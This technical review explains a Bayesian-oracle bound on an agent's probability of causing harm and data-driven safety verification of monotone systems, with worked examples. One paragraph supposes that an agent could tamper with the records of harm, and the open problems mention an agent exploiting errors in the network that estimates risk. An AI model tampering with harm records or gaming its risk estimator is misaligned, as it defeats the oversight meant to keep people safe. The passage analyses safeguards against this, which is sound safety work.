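In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider many competing hypotheses about the world instead of one model with an error limit. Each hypothesis assigns probabilities to possible observations and to harm from each action. It also has a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates as data arrive. They estimate the risk of an action as the highest probability of harm under any hypothesis that is still plausible. The usual estimate, the average over all hypotheses, can be far too low while the true hypothesis still has a small share of the probability.

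The method finds the plausible hypotheses by ranking all of them from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ·p, where p is the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is among those kept at every moment, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability of harm under any kept hypothesis.

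The proof uses the fact that data rarely lower the probability of the true hypothesis by a large factor. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true hypothesis. On average W never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that you can't expect to profit from holding, which has at most a one in twenty chance of ever growing twentyfold. As long as W stays below that level, the true hypothesis has a probability above δ·p, and hence above α. The test then keeps it, because the combined probability in the test is never more than 1.

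Suppose there are four hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 0.25, and we want 95 per cent confidence. Then α must be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so we choose 0.01. After we observe some data, the probabilities might be as follows.

| Hypothesis | Current probability | Probability of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.005 | 0.90 |

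We drop D, since 0.005 is less than 0.01 times the total of 1, and keep the others. The bound on the probability of harm is therefore 0.30, while the average over all four is 0.022. If the owner accepts risks of up to 5 per cent, the agent may act if it uses the average but not if it uses the bound.

A simpler rule works for independent observations from one fixed distribution. It picks the hypothesis with the highest product of current probability and probability of harm, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as the bound. With enough data the bound is valid, because the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. In the table, the rule picks A and gives 0.01, which is much too low if C is true.

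Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on an agent that repeatedly chose among ten options, where too high a reward set off an explosion and ended the game. The agent had 1,024 equally probable hypotheses about how rewards were determined, so 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below 0.00005. With α near zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions were frequent with α near 1, and values in between gave results similar to simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The theorem guarantees nothing here when α is above about 0.001, so the guarantee is available only where the safeguard is most cautious.

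If none of the hypotheses is true, p is zero and no positive α is small enough. With independent data, the probability then moves to the hypotheses that best match the observations, and these may all be wrong about a harm that has not happened yet. Suppose that under every hypothesis, the heater can warm the room by at most 5 degrees per hour, but it can actually deliver 7. Even the most cautious hypothesis then underestimates how fast the room can warm. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of a true hypothesis among their open problems, along with how to compute the probabilities for realistic sets of hypotheses and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in a neural network that estimates them.

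An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. Until it does, the hypotheses "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data. After the first tampering, the data favour the second hypothesis, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the safeguard very probably keeps both hypotheses until then. If tampering counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the safeguard can try to block the first attempt.

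### Bounds from measured runs

For a monotone system, we can get a bracket without any equations. We record one run that starts at or above every permitted starting state and another that starts at or below all of them. If there are no disturbances, every run from a permitted starting state stays between these two. The recordings come from the system itself, so we only need to know that its dynamics preserve order.

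Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues can use recordings that begin in forbidden states. In one of their examples, five species help each other to grow. The populations all start between 4 and 6, and they must never all be at 8 or above, or all at 2 or below. One recorded run starts with every population above 8, which is forbidden. By the fourth step, one population has dropped below 8 and stays there, while all five are still above 6, the highest permitted start. From that step on, the recording is an upper comparison system for every permitted start, and it stays out of the upper forbidden region.

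Their method automates this reasoning. For any state x, let t be the last step at which the recorded upper run was at or above x, and define

P(x) = 1/(t + 1)

If x is below the recorded state at step t, monotonicity puts the next state below the recorded state at step t + 1. P therefore never rises along a run. A lower recording gives a similar function Q. A program then searches for a sum of such functions, with nonnegative weights and a constant, that is at most zero at every permitted start and positive at every forbidden state. Since the sum never rises, no run can get from a permitted start to a forbidden state. For the five species, two recordings of 400 steps were enough, and the search took 7.3 seconds.

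The same approach can find safe actions. In a model of two road segments, Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues recorded one run in which 60 per cent of the traffic leaving the first segment entered the second, and another in which 50 per cent did. From these two runs, they proved that any constant share between 50 and 60 per cent keeps either segment from filling up and keeps the two from emptying at the same time.

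Recordings are finite, so the method also needs an assumption about what happens after they end, for example that the state stays within a known distance of its last recorded value. If there are disturbances, the method widens the recordings by the formula given earlier, which requires known Lipschitz constants. The two examples show how little data the method needs, but they use simulated recordings without disturbances, so they do not test it on a real system.

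Many closed loops are not monotone, because a correcting agent usually breaks the order. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, divide such systems into monotone parts. If x₁ lowers x₂, the part for x₂ takes −x₁ as its input, which makes that part monotone and puts the minus sign in the connection between the parts. They prove this is possible whenever no variable's effect on the next value of any variable changes sign.

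For each part of the system, the method trains a monotone neural network as a safety certificate, using the part's responses at the corners of a grid of boxes. Because both the part and the network preserve order, checking the corners of a box is enough to verify the whole box. The method assumes that the connections between parts are known. If those connections meet a certain condition, the certificates combine into a single certificate for the whole system.

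The largest test was a ring of genes in which each gene promotes the next and the last suppresses the first. With 5 genes, the method needed 310 samples and 0.4 minutes. With 50 genes, it needed 3,100 samples and 15 minutes, whereas a grid dividing each of the 50 variables into the same 20 intervals would have 20^50 boxes. But the problem is easy, because every level starts at 0.2 or below and can't rise above 0.2, while the forbidden states have every level at 0.8 or above. At a level of 0.2, a gene's product decays at a rate of 2 and is produced at a rate of at most 1. The test is therefore better evidence of how the number of samples and the running time grow than of how hard a problem the method can solve. The method also has to put each part into chosen states, which is simple in a simulator but may be impossible with a real machine.

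### Can data show that a system is monotone?

Both methods assume monotonicity. Alavi and colleagues expect it to come from knowledge of a part's physics or structure. In both examples by Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues, it comes from the equations that they otherwise withhold from the method.

One pair of runs that swap order under the same disturbances is enough to refute monotonicity. Confirming monotonicity from data is much harder, because a sound bracket needs every pair to stay in order, and a random sample without a failure shows only that failures are probably rare. The same limit applies to sampling a language model's replies.

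To cover the pairs we haven't tried, we need a limit on how quickly the system's slopes change. With the heater off, a room that starts one degree warmer is still 0.61 degrees warmer an hour later, so the slope of the hourly update is 0.61. If we measure this at one temperature and know that the slope changes by at most 0.1 per degree, it is positive for 6 degrees on either side. Measurements 12 degrees apart would then be enough. The number of measurements grows exponentially with the number of variables. Slopes of exactly zero are also a problem, because we can't distinguish them from slightly negative ones if our measurements have any error. A large system has many zero slopes, since most of its variables don't affect each other directly.

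A bracket can still hold when some slopes are slightly negative, if each recorded run is given a margin. Suppose no slope is below −ε and the widths of the box add up to at most W. In one step, a run can exceed the recorded upper run by at most ε·W, and any earlier excess is multiplied by at most L_x. The margin therefore has the same formula as for disturbances, with ε·W in place of L_w·D. For two rooms with ε = 0.01, W = 4 degrees and L_x = 0.8, a margin of 0.04/(1 − 0.8) = 0.2 degrees on each recorded run keeps the bracket sound, if the limit on the slopes also holds at unmeasured states.
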